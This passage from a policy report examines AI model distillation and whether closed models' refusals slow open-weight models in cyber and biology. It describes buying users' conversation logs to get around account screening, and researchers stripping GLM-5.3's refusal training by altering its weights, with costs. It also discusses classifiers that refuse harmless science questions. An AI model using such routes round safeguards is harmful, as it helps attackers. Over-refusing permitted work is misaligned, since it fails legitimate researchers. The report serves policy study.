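Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its classifier below 0.1%, and compares its robustness with that of the safeguards against bioweapons. At that rate, a million legitimate requests would produce fewer than 1,000 mistaken blocks. Since 24 September the company has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so a customer may pay without receiving an answer. Some developers have had to rework software that edits earlier parts of a conversation, although such editing is often legitimate. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That lost revenue makes a purely commercial motive for the defences a little less plausible, though protecting a lead over rivals is also worth a good deal.

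These drawbacks are fairly small because a request for hidden reasoning looks unusual. Questions about harmless science are harder to screen. A chemist who asks how to purify a compound for a new drug may write exactly the same question as someone building a training set, and no classifier can tell identical questions apart from the text alone. To keep such answers from a student model, a developer would have to withhold them from the chemist too, or find out who is asking.

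Developers already accept some of this loss. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that when classifiers for Claude Fable flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. A scientist still gets an answer, but from a less capable model, in the fields where the best model might be most useful to medicine. Better classifiers can flag fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that an earlier system made Claude more likely to refuse harmless questions, and reports that its successor has a much lower refusal rate and requires about 1% extra computation.

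A classifier that correctly lets harmless chemistry answers through also lets distillers collect them. Stricter screening might not help, since the very strict classifier in the chemistry experiment hardly reduced the student model's gain. Developers also sometimes want outsiders to train on scientific answers. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the life sciences as a field where a company may authorise distillation to produce a specialised model. Checking the identity of customers who want unrestricted help with science would let more of them keep access than blocking the subject would, but it would burden students, small laboratories and researchers in countries where verification is difficult.

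### Incentives and bought conversations

*Countering Model Distillation*, published by the American research institute RAND in September 2026, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they significantly raise its cost or substantially lower the quality of the resulting models. Broader policy tools might therefore be necessary.

Anthropic's own description of the economics supports this. If distillation provides powerful capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost, a developer could pay several times more for it and still save money. A student model that recovers half of a leading model's advantage may also be well worth having for a company that is far behind. An adversary interested in weapons might respond differently, since it needs far fewer answers and has no product to price, but those differences don't make it easier to deter.

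Distillers could also collect Claude's answers to other people's questions instead of asking their own. Variant's *License to Distill*, an analysis on an investment firm's website, describes two ways to do this. A company that gives customers access to Claude through its own software could record their conversations, or individual users could sell theirs. The analysis presents both as possibilities, so it is not evidence of how large such a trade is.

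Buying conversations would get around much of the account screening. Real customers would have asked the questions, at a human pace and for real purposes, so the developer would see nothing unusual in any account. Closing accounts after a sale would not recover the data.

Purchased conversation logs would still reflect the teacher model's refusals, because they contain only what the model wrote. They would also omit its hidden reasoning if the service never displayed it. A buyer would therefore get no direct answers about weapons, but could get many good answers to questions about chemistry, biology and programming that people had asked for their work. Because the buyer could not choose the questions, logs would be less suitable for a narrow subject than a collection planned in advance, unless there were enough logs to search for relevant ones.

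## What open-weight models can do in hazardous fields

If refusals kept much hazardous skill out of the open-weight models trained on closed models' answers, those open-weight models should be further behind in the fields where closed models refuse than in general ability, where closed models answer almost everything. Evaluators often measure this gap in months, from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that matches its performance.

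The test is hard to run. It requires an open-weight model that learned from closed ones, which its developer is unlikely to admit, and measurements of both lags on comparable tests. Cybersecurity comes closest to meeting these conditions. Much of the recent evidence there concerns two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GLM-5.3 (August 2026).

### GLM-5.3 in simulated attacks

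Anthropic, which accuses Z.ai of trying to distil Claude, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and therefore limited access to trusted security specialists.

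Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. OpenAI also used this test of browser exploits in its cyber experiment. In another test, developed by Anthropic, a model has to take full control of which instructions a program carries out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview. Two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0%. GLM-5.3 attempted 100 of these tasks, so its 4% is only four successes. Its lower score than Mythos Preview on either test could easily be due to chance.

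Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figures for Reuters and noted that nobody had independently verified them.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws and confirming them | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
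| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if refusals had held GLM-5.3 back. Closed models help people find and repair flaws but refuse most requests to build advanced attacks, so a model trained on their answers might match them at finding flaws but fall behind at exploiting those flaws. But exploitation is the harder skill, and closed models have only recently become good at it, so the same pattern would probably appear even if they had refused nothing.

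The near-tie with Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, and it suggests the opposite. Anthropic never put that model on general sale, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected many of its answers. Z.ai could have trained on weaker closed models that were on sale, but these would probably have refused much of the work of building exploits. Yet about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 was doing almost as well. Withholding the best model from the public is a stricter measure than training it to refuse, but it does not seem to have kept the skill out of open-weight models for long.

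Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so an outside check is useful. The security company Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

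### How long the model's own refusals lasted

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen its safeguards against misuse (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). The safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

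*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of building exploits. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than expected, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Of the three safeguards, only the refusal training was part of the weights, so anyone could now run a copy without Z.ai's screening or monitoring.

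GLM-5.3's refusal training was fairly weak. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. The 100% came from a copy whose weights they had altered to remove refusals. According to Kumari, the alteration cut the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, and general scientific ability stayed broadly the same.

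Tom's Hardware reports that removing the refusals from GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, took 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost about $4,400. The altered version still refused 14% of harmful requests. Altering the full model may have cost more, but an attacker may not need to pay for it, because several developers had released modified copies within days of the launch.

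Tom's Hardware argues that the cost of running the model is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.3 needs about eight high-end chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or around $30 an hour to rent. On that estimate, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That would deter a teenager at home, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal group and even less likely to deter a government.

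The Tom's Hardware estimate may also be too high, since it assumes that the rented machine handles one stream of text at a time. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of work. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Someone using an altered copy would have to arrange their own hosting, which would probably cost more than that but less than the Tom's Hardware estimate implies.

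### Lags in cybersecurity and in general ability

Two government bodies have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measured general ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It combined scores from many tests into an overall scale and looked for the closed model that scored about the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and several long simulated attacks. The longest attack it describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

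The table's general-ability figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a separate evaluation that CAISI published in May 2026. The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a September CAISI assessment that Kumari describes.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
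| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | Not stated | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Not stated | About 4 months |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the same agency assessed the same model in both. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models in general ability and four months behind in cybersecurity. If refusals had a strong effect, it would be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. But the difference is small, and it comes from approximate matches to closed models from December and February, respectively.

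Another estimate, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, put the general lag at about four months in May 2026. By that estimate, open-weight models would be slightly slower to catch up in cybersecurity, where AISI's range is four to seven months, than in general. But the two organisations used different tests, which alone could explain a gap of a month or two. Neither comparison shows the long extra lag one would expect if refusals mattered a great deal.

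The lag is longer on simulated attacks, but AISI treats those results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The longer lag may not be a sign of withheld knowledge, since a student model that is poor at long plans would do badly on these tests even if its teachers had refused nothing.

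The individual scores in CAISI's report can be used to compare how models do on work that closed models refuse and on work they permit. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult hacking puzzles, measure cyber skills. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, which is harmless work that any closed model will do.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
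|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience, olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was about as far behind GPT-5.5 on harmless programming as on hacking. It got 53% of GPT-5.5's score on PortBench, the programming test, and 53% and 56% on the hacking tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. The gaps were less even against the other models. Compared with Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 did worst on ExploitBench, where it got 37% of that model's score, and it got 52% on PortBench. These ratios are crude, because ten points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another.

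The gaps were similar a year earlier. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, the largest differences were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that the two countries' models performed about equally well on science and knowledge questions. Software engineering and cyber tasks both require a model to carry out many steps with tools, which DeepSeek's models did less well at the time. That probably explains the gaps better than refusals do, because closed models don't refuse ordinary software engineering, and DeepSeek was far behind in that too.

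AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cyber capabilities had shrunk. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI warned that this finding did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated much of that jump on the exploit tests soon afterwards.

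Refusals can also make the lag between open-weight and closed models look shorter than it is. In its capability tests, CAISI turned off the separate classifiers around the closed models but left their trained refusals in place, so any refusals would have lowered those models' scores. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI separately checked its willingness to work on ten exploit-building tasks. AISI's results may instead overstate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' best performance.

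### Scores in biology and chemistry

Refusals should protect more in biology than in cybersecurity, so a longer lag between closed and open-weight models in biology would be better evidence that refusals work than anything in the cyber results. Nobody appears to have published such a finding, and AISI states that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently invented a procedure could score high. The results therefore do not show what GLM-5.2 learned.

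The general science tests measure correct answers but contain little that a closed model would refuse. On GPQA Diamond, the four models in the table scored between 90.9% and 95.5%, which leaves almost no room for a gap. FrontierScience separates them somewhat more, with GLM-5.2 between 4.5 and 8.5 points behind. But CAISI used only its science olympiad problems, which a model can do very well on without knowing how to culture a virus.

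The most useful biology scores are still those from OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, which also tested three rival open-weight models and a version of o3 that did not refuse. The three rivals appear to have trailed o3 on most of the tests, by a few points on some and by more on the test about unpublished protocols. Kimi K2, one of the rivals, roughly matched o3 on the test of little-documented know-how.

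These scores are over a year old, and OpenAI did not work out which earlier closed model each open-weight model resembled, so they can't be used to calculate how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The scores also have more than one possible explanation. A student model's scores would drop most on unpublished protocols if its teachers withheld details, but the same would happen if it had trained on less text or was worse at diagnosing faults.

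The only comparison in chemistry favours the open-weight model. DeepSeek-R1 outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the harmless synthesis tasks used by Kaunismaa and colleagues, and it came out about seven months after that version of Claude. The lag in ordinary organic chemistry may therefore have been shorter than seven months at the time, but both models had helped write the reference answers, and no closed model would have refused the tasks.

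In simulated intelligence work and conventional weapons development, the open-weight models Anthropic tested typically ranked between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class models, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. This rough result puts them behind the frontier, but Anthropic does not compare that gap with the models' gap in general ability.

There are too few scores for biology and chemistry, and the tests differ too much, to show whether open-weight models lag further in those fields than in others. Good measurements exist only for the field where refusals were least likely to matter.

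### Other causes of the same lag

If better data did show a longer lag in biology, refusals could be the cause, but the developer might also have put little effort into biology because its customers pay for programming. CNAS concedes this problem in its report on distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and engineering than on tests of abstract reasoning. This could be because science and engineering skills are easier to extract from a teacher model, or because developers with limited resources concentrated on skills that earn money. CNAS says the two causes would leave "identical signatures".

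A short lag is hard to interpret for the same reason. An open-weight model may be only four months behind in cybersecurity because refusals did nothing, or because its developer worked unusually hard to make up for them. To measure the effect of refusals, we would need to know how far behind the model would have been if its teacher models had no refusal training. If the answer is one month, refusals added three months to the lag, and if it is four, they added nothing.

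Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, every gain came from post-training (the training after pre-training), and cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests.

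Reinforcement learning, which made a large difference in OpenAI's cyber experiment, could explain this jump without any teacher. But the model card doesn't rule out distillation. Developers usually train on a teacher's answers during post-training, so the statement that "every gain comes from post-training" would also be true of a model that had learned a lot from Claude.

Open-weight models may also gain hazardous abilities from public data. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The remembered code gave an early clue in some runs and supported something the model had already found in others. A model that remembers the original program can detect what has changed. GLM-5.3 probably remembers the code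 from the public text it trained on, so this part of its success didn't require training on another model's answers. Because the model could rely on memory, the test overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar code. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear that memory improves GLM-5.3's results more than those of its rivals.

The known extraction campaigns do not match the test results well either. Moonshot AI was one of three companies that Anthropic accused of extraction in February, yet its Kimi K3 scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking control of programs. Z.ai was not among the three, and its model came close to Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence that distillation does not contribute much to cyber skill, because Anthropic can report only the extraction it detects, and Moonshot may have used the answers for other subjects.

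Some researchers think they can recognise a distilled model from its behaviour. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Even if Graphistry is right, we would know only that Z.ai used those models' answers, not which of GLM-5.2's skills came from them.

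### The dispute over how much distillation contributes

Several specialists doubt that distillation explains much of the progress of Chinese models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has called the reaction to it a panic. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions on the companies involved but acknowledge that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed". They explain that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and do not always improve the resulting model. OpenAI saw no benefit when it trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions to hacking exercises.

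CNAS thinks the contribution is large, partly because of the volume of data. Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. CNAS argues that even if the exchanges were divided among the three accused companies, each company's share would exceed DeepSeek's figure by orders of magnitude.

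The three companies did not collect equal amounts of data. An equal third would have been 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's dataset. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax would have received roughly 120 to 325 billion tokens from its more than 13 million exchanges. DeepSeek would have received 1.4 to 3.8 billion from about 150,000 exchanges, which is less than it had used for R1. So the detected campaign could have been a major source of training data for MiniMax but probably not for DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek collected much more that Anthropic missed.

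CNAS also argues that the companies' investment in distillation suggests it is useful. They are technically skilled and compete in a ruthless market, so investing in it without a benefit "would be a remarkable strategic error". CNAS adds that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. It also says that China has few firms selling the expert-written data and training environments that American developers buy, so Chinese developers may depend on American models to fill the gap.

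The companies' persistence in distilling closed models is reasonable evidence that distillation is worth its cost. But that cost is low, so distillation could be worthwhile even if it contributed only a little. The companies mostly wanted to improve programming, reasoning and tool use, so their persistence is better evidence about those skills than about anything closed models refuse to provide.
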